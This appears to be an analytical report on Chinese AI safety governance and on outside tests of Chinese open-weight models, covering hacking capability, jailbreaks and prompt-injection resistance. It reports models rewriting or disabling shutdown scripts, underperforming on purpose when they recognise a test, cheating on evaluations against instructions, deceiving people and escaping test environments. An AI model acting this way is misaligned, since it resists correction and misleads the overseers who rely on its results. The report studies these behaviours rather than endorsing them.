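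Some results from 2026 are public. In the first quarter, CAICT tested agents that run on users' own devices and found that they rarely produced harmful text, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT also invited companies to register for tests in June and July and promised to publicise the results. However, the categories it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and as of that spring Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test the rest and publish the results. Including deception in the benchmark therefore suggests that CAICT takes the subject seriously, but not that it knows how often Chinese models deceive people.

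CAICT acknowledged in the preface to its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, that AI was becoming harder to evaluate and that traditional management methods did not fit it well.

### What companies must do, and what they may do

TC260's safety frameworks cover many of the dangers that the registration tests leave out, but they are voluntary. The committee released the third edition on September 14, 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 prepared it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the 2025 edition's acknowledgements included Alibaba and Huawei, so developers have had some influence over the frameworks.

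TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from its use, and its wider effects on society. The inherent risks include models that take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators or hide what they can do. One passage describes models that disabled a shutdown script, did worse on purpose when they recognised a test, or broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and doesn't name the models or their developers, so the passage doesn't show what Chinese companies have told the government.

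The committee also sees signs that AI has started to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and asks whether people can foresee and control where this leads. The same list of risks includes foreign export controls, which threaten the supply of chips and software. Export controls would not be called a "safety" risk in English, but the Chinese term *anquan* covers security as well as safety.

Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), describes the framework as a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may follow. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about the 2025 edition, suggests that the CAC likes this arrangement because it kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates without rushing to issue further binding rules after those on generative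 AI.

Voluntary guidance can become compulsory in practice. TC260's list of 31 risks is now part of a national standard. According to *TC260 National AI Standards*, a guide from the compliance vendor Tech Jacks Solutions, China introduced four generative AI standards in 2025, and only the one on labels is formally mandatory. The standard with the 31 risks is "recommended". But China Media Project points out that a company has to meet the CAC's standards to get the registration it needs.

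| Document or test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2023 measures on generative AI | Binding |
| 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities | Binding for a product's maker |
| Labelling standard | Binding |
| Standard with the 31 risks | Formally recommended; in practice needed for registration |
| TC260's Framework 3.0 | Voluntary |
| CAICT's tests | Voluntary |
| Life-cycle safety standards and AI law | Planned |

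TC260 also published a guideline on ethics and safety in May 2026. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* explains that it creates no new rules. More may come from a working group on AI safety that the committee set up in March 2026. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group, and his deputies come from bodies including CNCERT, CAICT and a research institute of the police ministry. At the first meeting, Zhou called for the group to anticipate frontier risks. TC260's priorities for the year, published days later, were more immediate and included agents, safety guardrails and chatbots that imitate people.

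Legislation has become a higher priority. In mid-2025, AI Safety in China found no rush to pass an AI law. Later that year, China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. Concordia AI read this as a sign of continued attention, but the clause gave companies no new duties. In July 2026, the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up the passage of an AI law, according to TMTPost.

On November 3, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's high-technology department, announced plans for safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. AiSeek's news summary *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that officials also plan laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Wang promised regular reviews of how well the rules were working, but the reports give no timetable.

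Life-cycle standards could close the largest gap in the present system if they apply to models that companies use internally before or instead of a public launch. A law proposed by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would go further by having developers monitor and assess the risk of a catastrophe caused by loss of control or by failures that spread between systems. Officials haven't said whether they will adopt the idea.

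At the press conference, Wang also called for countries to work more closely on vulnerability notices and risk warnings (Sina Finance, 2026). The 2021 rules would limit how much Chinese researchers could take part, because they can't share most unpublished vulnerabilities with foreigners.

### Safety baseline or political test

Defenders of the Chinese system argue that binding duties give companies a firmer baseline than voluntary pledges. A company can weaken its own pledge with little consequence, but the CAC can keep its chatbot off the Chinese market. Carme Artigas, a former co-chair of the United Nations' advisory body on AI, praised China's "very strict rules" in Shanghai in July 2026 and said other countries could learn from them. At the same event, Zhang Linghan, who heads the AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, called China's labelling rules a world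 first, according to CCTV News.

There is some evidence of enforcement. In September 2025, police found that a company supplying AI training data had processed people's faces without assessing the effect on their privacy. They punished the company and ordered it to correct the problem. The labels may also help investigators. A university team told reporters that hidden marks had cut the time to trace a piece of fake news from an average of 72 hours to 12, though the faster time came from a single case.

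钟's article also describes a case from August 2025, when prosecutors in Shanghai investigated a company's image model because it would draw soldiers smoking, tattooed or in revealing clothes. 钟 calls this serious damage to the image of the military. The case is closer to what critics object to, and a safety investigation on this subject would be unusual in most democracies.

China Media Project bases its criticism on sample questions that were on sale as a supplement to the standard. A body involved in drafting the standard helped write them. The samples treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and democratisation in Taiwan as a threat to national unity. They include some academic research and public art under "terrorism and extremism". A chatbot that gave an ordinary, accurate answer to some of these questions could fail.

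China Media Project also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models gave stock statements about the government's work and named no programmes. Alibaba's model recommended some but also praised government initiatives. One question to each model is a small test, but the DeepSeek answer came through an outside provider, so the political control is probably trained into the model itself and not just applied by filters on the company's own website.

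The samples cannot show how much of a company's question bank is political. TC260's 2024 requirements give a better idea:

- **"Core socialist values":** eight risks, with at least 50 questions each.
- **Discrimination:** nine risks, with at least 50 questions each.
- **Commercial violations, other people's rights, and reliability in specialised services:** 14 risks, with at least 20 questions each.

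In a bank of the minimum size, 2,000 questions, at least 400 must therefore concern "core socialist values" and at least 730 must concern the other headings. The company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes, so "core socialist values" could take up anything from 20% to about 64% of the bank. The share of political questions would be somewhat smaller, because that heading also covers violence, obscenity and ethnic hatred.

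The minimum requirements therefore don't support the claim that the tests "largely" measure political conformity, although it could be true of a particular company's question bank. The requirements better support the critics' claim about priorities, since political risks come first on the list and a company has to prepare extra questions on sensitive subjects to show that its chatbot refuses or answers correctly.

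As defenders say, the duties are real, and many concern privacy, discrimination and false information. But none of the five headings is about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. AI Safety in China likewise found that the first national AI security standards dealt with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. On the dangers that most American safety frameworks address, the binding tests give China little advantage over a voluntary pledge.

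In an interview with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which ChinAI summarises, Zhang explained that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The system for handling those dangers depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". This is consistent with the monthly refresh of the question bank, because those questions test a public chatbot's answers, not the most dangerous things a new model can do.

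Such a system needs researchers who recognise a danger and are willing to report it, and officials who can act on the report. A researcher may hesitate if the report could delay a launch, and an official may not be able to judge a technical warning. The arrangement could still work well in a small field where the leading scientists know the regulators personally, but outsiders would be able to check very little of it.

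### Rules without files

Outsiders can read nearly all of these rules but almost none of the files that companies submit. The CAC's list of registered chatbots shows which passed, but not how many failed, which questions they failed on, or how many companies withdrew. The public record could look the same whether or not officials had privately required Alibaba to test if a model helps with biological weapons.

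The secrecy prevents defenders from showing that binding duties have made Chinese models safer, and critics from showing what officials ask for beyond the published list. The CAC could narrow the dispute without exposing trade secrets by publishing how many applications it rejects and which of the 31 risks led to the rejections.

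## Outside tests of downloadable Chinese models

Outsiders can't read the test results that Chinese companies file with the CAC, but they can download many of the models and test them. Government institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan have done this, and so have private companies. Because the developers publish little, these tests are the best public evidence of how dangerous the leading Chinese models are.

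### What the weights reveal

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a typical case. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, without sending Z.ai any questions. Z.ai therefore couldn't refuse the test, see the questions or switch to a safer version partway through. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, which checked both its own set-up and Z.ai's figures.

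Researchers who have a model's weights can study its internal calculations and test it without the filters that a company puts around its online service. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer can't change or withdraw a copy once someone is using it. Another team can therefore repeat a test on exactly the same model.

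Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable downloadable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Most of the serious testers are therefore governments and companies.

Having a model's weights lets outside testers run tests that a hosted version may not allow. British and American testers examined a hosted version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights, and the hosting arrangement restricted which tests they could run. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and that estimate has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

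Published weights leave several things hidden:

- **Training data.** Developers of open-weight models usually keep this private. The weights alone can't settle whether DeepSeek trained a model on OpenAI's outputs.
- **Earlier versions.** Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from later training. Outsiders can compare the two releases, but not the versions in between, so they can't see when the new abilities appeared.
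- **Internal use.** A company can use a stronger model for its own research and never release it.
- **The developer's own tests.** CAISI looked for results that Z.ai had reported on GLM-5.2's cyber abilities, its safeguards and its resistance to hijacking, and found none. Z.ai may have run such tests privately or not at all.

### How far behind the Americans

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the scores with a method that exam boards use to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

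p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts capability to a scale on which each 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of success are therefore about 14 times V4 Pro's, so on a task where V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

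DeepSeek's published results put its model only about two months behind. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. On three sets of competition mathematics, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, so these questions barely separate the two. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can't train on private questions, so the PortBench result is more informative.

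CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, and the US government has an interest in showing that its chip controls work. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it also published a finding in DeepSeek's favor, that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

UK AISI concentrated on hacking. It gave models 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table combines these results with CAISI's broader tests and UK AISI's December results for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

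| Chinese model | Test | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks, five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks, four fields | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
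| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three newer simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4 months |

The British institute summarises its July results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in most of 2025. This range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag on long attacks. On The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model when it came out, so V4 Pro's lag there was more than seven months.

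Kimi K3 did better than either of the earlier Chinese models. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

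Small differences between scores don't mean much in tests like these. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment of that model and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3 two weeks later.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Several groups have tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026. Z.ai reports in its model card that the model more than doubles GLM-5.2's scores on benchmarks for exploiting software flaws. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double GLM-5.2's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. The institute's result supported Z.ai's claim, whereas outside tests of DeepSeek had shown that company's self-reported scores to be too favorable.

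AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's own Mythos model. CAISI estimated the lag at about four months. Irregular, a security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 was more modestly capable of carrying out long attacks. The model completed 3 of the firm's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment.

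In December, Kimi K3.1 Pro became the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 on UK AISI's newer networks, according to the institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On one network, Kimi finished the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. A difference of one is not meaningful with so few attempts, so it is accurate to call the models comparable. Neither model finished the hardest network.

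AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the newer networks include real-time antivirus software and up-to-date machines, and that Kimi still got around these defences in some runs. The added defences also address an objection to The Last Ones, which had no security software and a deliberate way in.

Nearly all the recent tests by foreign governments are about hacking. Hacking is easier to score than most other dangers because an attack on a simulated network either succeeds or fails. The British institute warns readers not to infer anything about other abilities from its results. A model four months behind in hacking could be much further behind, or ahead, in helping someone make a pathogen.

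### Weak safeguards

The same tests showed that safeguards on Chinese models do little to stop a determined user. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack without an obviously malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing in the British tests.

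GLM-5.2 did well on one measure, CAISI's test of whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in the emails, calendar entries or documents it reads. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI searched automatically for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed models.

GLM-5.3's results were worse. In an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the method. The same methods always failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and would benefit if customers thought open-weight models were dangerous. But Irregular also found the safeguards weak, as GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks.

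CAISI tested the American models with the filters that protect their online services, but tested GLM-5.2 without filters because a downloaded model has none. These comparisons fairly represent what an attacker would face in each case, but they don't show that Z.ai is worse than American companies at training a model to refuse. To compare the training itself, CAISI would have to remove the American filters too.

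### DeepSeek pays for a test

DeepSeek commissioned the most detailed recent safety test of a Chinese model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares an August update of V4 Pro with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance, which did not depend on the findings, and could not review, revise or veto them.

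Concordia tested the model through an online connection, with and without extra filters, and did not work on the weights directly. The tests measured how the model answers, but not what someone might achieve by retraining a downloaded copy, so the results may overstate how well the safeguards would hold up after release.

| Area | What Concordia found |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Can help users find and exploit flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
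| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some tests; may help with laboratory problems and reading DNA sequences |
| Chemical risks | Substantial knowledge, but below the strongest models tested |
| Manipulation | Easier to spot than its predecessor's attempts; avoids harmful persuasion more often, but less often than other models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself; rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without filters and 12% with them |

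The model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. Its safeguards had improved since April, but when testers attacked them and adapted to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Turning on filters recovered 18 to 47 of those points. With filters on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but people who download the weights can choose not to use filters.

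This is a problem for the release policy DeepSeek published about a week later, which ranks models by ability alone, although staff must also estimate the remaining risk. Based on Concordia's findings, the August model would probably fall in the policy's lowest tier in every area and need only a standard safety assessment. But Concordia stresses that lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower risk in use, because weak safeguards can offset limited ability.

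The terms of the contract were good, but DeepSeek chose the tester, and a company that dislikes a report can hire another tester next time. Still, Concordia's findings are too unflattering to look like advertising. The Beijing organisation publicly reported that a leading Chinese model had tried to avoid being shut down, which is hard to reconcile with a general ban on alarming safety results.

Concordia also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it calls the first third-party platform of its kind in China. The platform uses benchmarks and simulated attacks to track misuse and loss-of-control risks across frontier models. It is a useful check on commissioned reports because it doesn't depend on one developer's willingness to pay.

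### When a model recognises a test

Concordia checked its test records for signs that the model had recognised it was being evaluated. It often found such signs on some standard benchmarks, including the one on shutdown, and advises caution with those results.

Recognising the test could raise or lower the model's score. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the model recognised the test in half the cases, and resisted shutdown in 20% of those and 60% of the others. The overall rate would be 40%, but 60% would be the better guide to real use. A model might also resist more often when it recognised the test, because it was playing along with what looked like a puzzle. If the two rates were swapped, the overall rate would still be 40%, but 20% would be the better guide. Publishing separate rates for the two groups would help, as long as the records reliably show when the model has recognised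 a test. They may not, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

A single evaluation can't show whether Chinese models recognise tests more often than they used to. TC260 evidently takes the problem seriously, since its September framework describes models that deliberately did worse when they noticed a test. Outsiders with the weights can look for signs of recognition in a model's internal calculations as well as in its written answers.

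Models can also distort results by cheating. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. A tester who counted only correct answers would have overrated its skill and missed the broken instruction. Concordia saw milder cheating in DeepSeek's model, which sometimes searched for answers directly or exploited weaknesses in the test environment, though it rarely found an exact shortcut.

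In September 2026 Reuters counted at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions, according to AsiaOne. There was no evidence at that point that any had escaped its operators' control, though agents at American companies had. MiniMax later announced that its M4 model could break out of a test environment.

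### Will the weights stay public?

Most of these tests depend on Chinese developers continuing to publish their weights. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that on July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi Jinping urged his audience at an AI conference in Shanghai to take a "rare, historic opportunity" to promote open source. In the same speech he called for security and controllability, and closed by asking for better measures against loss of control.

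Chinese officials could stop the release of powerful models and still say that they support open source. Chinese doesn't clearly distinguish open-source software from open-weight models, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. In March, for example, Xinhua applied the term "open source" to the architecture of AI chips.

Ten days before the speech, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models. Cheung and Wang add that officials at the meetings raised the idea of making the leakage or theft of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. Uren (2026) wrote in a Lawfare newsletter that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. Uploading weights to a foreign website makes them available in every country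 at once, so an export control could in effect restrict publication.

*China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts said a change in regulation might be imminent. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3 that month and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August.

#### Undecided, or moving towards tiers

Graham Webster, who edits DigiChina at Stanford University, thinks that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control. The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights if it wanted to, so officials must have considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Webster goes through the dangers that might change their minds:

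- **Dissent.** Webster doubts that this would be the trigger. Developers train political limits into the models, and anyone who used a model to organise opposition would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor users.
- **Cyberattacks.** These could tip the balance, but China was already vulnerable to foreign hackers, and an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model.
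- **Biological and chemical weapons.** A convincing demonstration could alarm the leadership. Officials might respond by requiring developers to remove dangerous information from training data instead of banning publication.
- **Unknown dangers.** Since Chinese models trail American ones by some months, officials may expect the Americans to run into new problems first, leaving China time to react.

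In August, Webster asked what would happen if a Chinese open-weight model became as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Within four months, GLM-5.3 had nearly equalled Mythos in Anthropic's own test of working attacks, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on three networks, and officials had still let both companies publish the weights. If Beijing does limit the hacking ability of open models, the limit is probably above the level of these two, unless officials underestimated them.

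Sunny Cheung and Shijie Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, think the government is converging on a tiered system. They cite a proposal that Chen Bing, of Nankai University, made at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Under it, companies would register basic open-source technology with the government. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology central to national security would stay closed, or open only to a strictly controlled group. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, such as those that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

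In late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, explained the idea to a general audience. This suggests official interest, since such an account would be unlikely to promote a plan the leadership disliked. But Cheung and Wang acknowledge that the tiers were not in legislation, and a legal scholar's proposal is far from a State Council decision. Webster's description fits the evidence from that summer better. The two views are similar, though, because Webster also expects officials to intervene once they consider the risk too high.

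#### What developers have done themselves

Companies have moved towards tiers faster than the published rules have. DeepSeek wrote tiers into its own policy. On August 14, Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai admits in the model card that this ability developed faster than it expected.

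The two-week delay is evidence that a Chinese developer will hold back a release for safety reasons and say so publicly. It seems to have achieved little, because Anthropic could still get past the safeguards in most attempts a month later. It also gave the rest of the world little time to repair its software.

According to Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Changing the model itself is a better approach for an open-weight model than adding filters, because users can simply switch filters off. They might still be able to restore the ability with further training.

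The British results are a reason to doubt that Moonshot reduced the danger very much, but they don't prove that the effort failed. Writing an exploit for a newly discovered flaw is only one part of an attack, and a model can do well on a simulated network by finding passwords and moving between machines. Moonshot may have weakened the skill it targeted without weakening the others. Checking this would require running the same exploit tests on the model before and after the change, and only Moonshot has the earlier version.

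#### Is publication itself the danger?

Critics of open release don't think the weights' value to testers outweighs their value to attackers. UK AISI describes the risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible once a developer publishes a dangerous model. The developer can no longer watch for abuse, ban a user or withdraw the model. Because open models lag behind closed ones, defenders have perhaps four to seven months to prepare before attackers can download a model with similar abilities. Anthropic used its head start to give Mythos to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

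A senior engineer at Zhipu took the opposite view, telling Cheung and Wang that few people have the computing power to use the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has enough, already has better models. But the models are now cheaper than this suggests for anyone who rents computing by the token. The British institute estimated that a full-length attempt at its simulated network would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' prices, compared with roughly $85 for the Claude models in its comparison. A criminal group could afford many attempts, although DeepSeek's model was also much less likely to get far.

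Defenders can use the same models, and they don't need an American company's approval to do so. Whether that makes up for the harm depends on whether defenders or attackers act faster. A well-staffed bank may find and fix its security flaws within days of a release, but a small hospital may leave its own unfixed for years.

Companies may also stop releasing model weights for business reasons. Webster thinks this is the most likely reason Alibaba kept its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model closed, since its large cloud business can sell access. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba resumed releasing the weights of its top models and, like Moonshot, sought a share of the revenue from other companies that host them. If either company closed its best models, foreign institutes could still test the online versions, but the company could see the questions, block the account or change the model between tests. The institutes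 would need the developer's permission to do more, as Concordia had from DeepSeek.

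## Researchers, institutes and governments: the record of contact across borders

Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model, but foreign institutes depend on people in China to tell them about unreleased models or tests that went wrong. Chinese AI scientists talk to foreigners often and in public, but most of those who do are professors and policy advisers. The reported travel limits mainly affect engineers and executives at private companies.

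### Who needs permission to travel

In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that Chinese agencies had begun to require some leading AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. A longer version of the story, ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), adds that the people affected include founders, researchers and executives, and that officials chose them for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. The government had already restricted travel by nuclear scientists and prominent academics for years, and state-owned companies have long held their senior executives' passports.

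Bloomberg's sources asked for anonymity, and the industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment. In *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, Ghosh (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report.

In late September, Bloomberg reported that some AI and chip executives' spouses and children also needed approval to leave the country, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of that report, adds that this was not a complete ban and that it was unclear whether every restricted employee's family was covered. TNW's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes a requirement for staff to hand over their passports as effectively an exit ban without judicial review.

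Bloomberg also relays two earlier cases from newspaper reports. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two founders of Manus from leaving China while investigating its sale to Meta.

| Limit | Who it affects | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
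| Ban after a breach of technology-export rules | Any citizen | High: published regulation |
| Ban during the Manus investigation | Two founders | Fairly good: a specific case, from the Financial Times |
| Advice to avoid the United States | Leading founders and researchers | Moderate: one newspaper's report, and not a ban |
| Approval before foreign trips | Some staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other firms | Moderate: Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
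| Approval for relatives | Some AI and chip executives | Moderate: also Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| Surrender of passports | DeepSeek staff, then others | Low: second-hand trade press |

According to TNW, the limits at first affected a handful of DeepSeek staff and now affect several thousand researchers. Bloomberg said in May that it was unclear how widely they would apply, and none of the reports shows how often officials refuse approval. The limits would be close to a ban if officials approved one trip in ten, but would mainly cause delay and discourage people from applying if they approved nine in ten. TNW also cites an 89% fall since 2017 in the migration of AI talent to the United States, but nearly all of that period came before the 2026 limits, so they can't explain most of the fall.

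Premier Li Qiang signed the published regulation in July, and it took effect on September 15, 2026 (Xinhua, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration*, 2026). Its technology clause lets the commerce ministry and other central departments impose exit bans on citizens who have broken technology export rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security (English translation in Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). The clause sets no time limit on these bans, whereas a citizen who endangers national security by committing crimes abroad can face a ban of six months to three years.

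Officials normally have to give a banned person written notice of the facts, reasons and means of appeal, but they can withhold it if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. A researcher could therefore learn of a ban only at the airport, and even a careful survey of Chinese AI staff would miss people who don't yet know they are on a list.

The approvals that Bloomberg described started months before the new regulation, for people whom nobody had accused of breaking an export rule. Officials' assurances that ordinary travellers have nothing to fear are about the regulation and don't cover these approvals. The CAC said that the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activities, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), and the immigration authority made a similar point in Global Times' *New exit-entry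 rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026).

China's existing exit law could explain those approvals better than the regulation does. Song and Guan, two lawyers writing for the Chinese firm Han Kun (2026), conclude that the regulation did not create a completely new system of exit approval. They point out that the existing law already lets central authorities stop any citizen whose departure they think may endanger national security or interests. Officials could therefore have used it to keep a DeepSeek engineer in the country before September.

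China's rules on overseas investment from June 2026 limit technical help as well as travel. According to The Jerusalem Post, investors may not transfer export-banned technology by sending technical staff abroad, giving guidance across borders or arranging foreign training. The rules cover only technology already banned from export, so a lecture on safety testing would usually still be allowed. They would matter more to a company that wanted to send engineers abroad to help a foreign team with a restricted system.

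### What the secrecy laws cover

Three other laws affect what researchers can share, whether or not they travel. The state secrets law, which China revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology and requires people with access to classified material to get approval before leaving the country. Under the 2021 Data Security Law, companies must pass a security assessment before they send certain "important data" abroad, and they can't give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without permission. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data that bear on national security and interests, even if they aren't formally classified.

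China's laws on state secrets, data and national security don't ban research on AI safety, and dozens of Chinese safety papers appear each month. The laws' effect probably depends on what a researcher wants to share. Someone who finds a new way to jailbreak an open-weight model can usually publish it, because the model is already public. Someone who learns that an unreleased model can break into power-company networks has a harder decision, because officials could treat the result as a state secret, sensitive data or a matter of national security.

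The second researcher may say nothing even if officials would have allowed disclosure, because the penalties are severe, the terms are broad and most of the benefit of telling a foreign institute goes to other people. A foreign visitor to the company could not tell whether an official had ordered the silence, a lawyer had advised it or the company had never run the test.

### The scientists who do speak

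The International AI Safety Report, a survey of what is known about advanced AI and its risks, is the best example of open contact. The British government started it after its 2023 summit on AI safety and asked the Canadian Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio to lead it. In a Carnegie Endowment study, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) find that three leading Chinese scientists helped oversee the 2025 report. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on its expert panel, and Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers.

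The report also reached Chinese policy circles. In May 2026 an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, cited it to argue that AI risks had become a global issue. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the essay, which warns that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.

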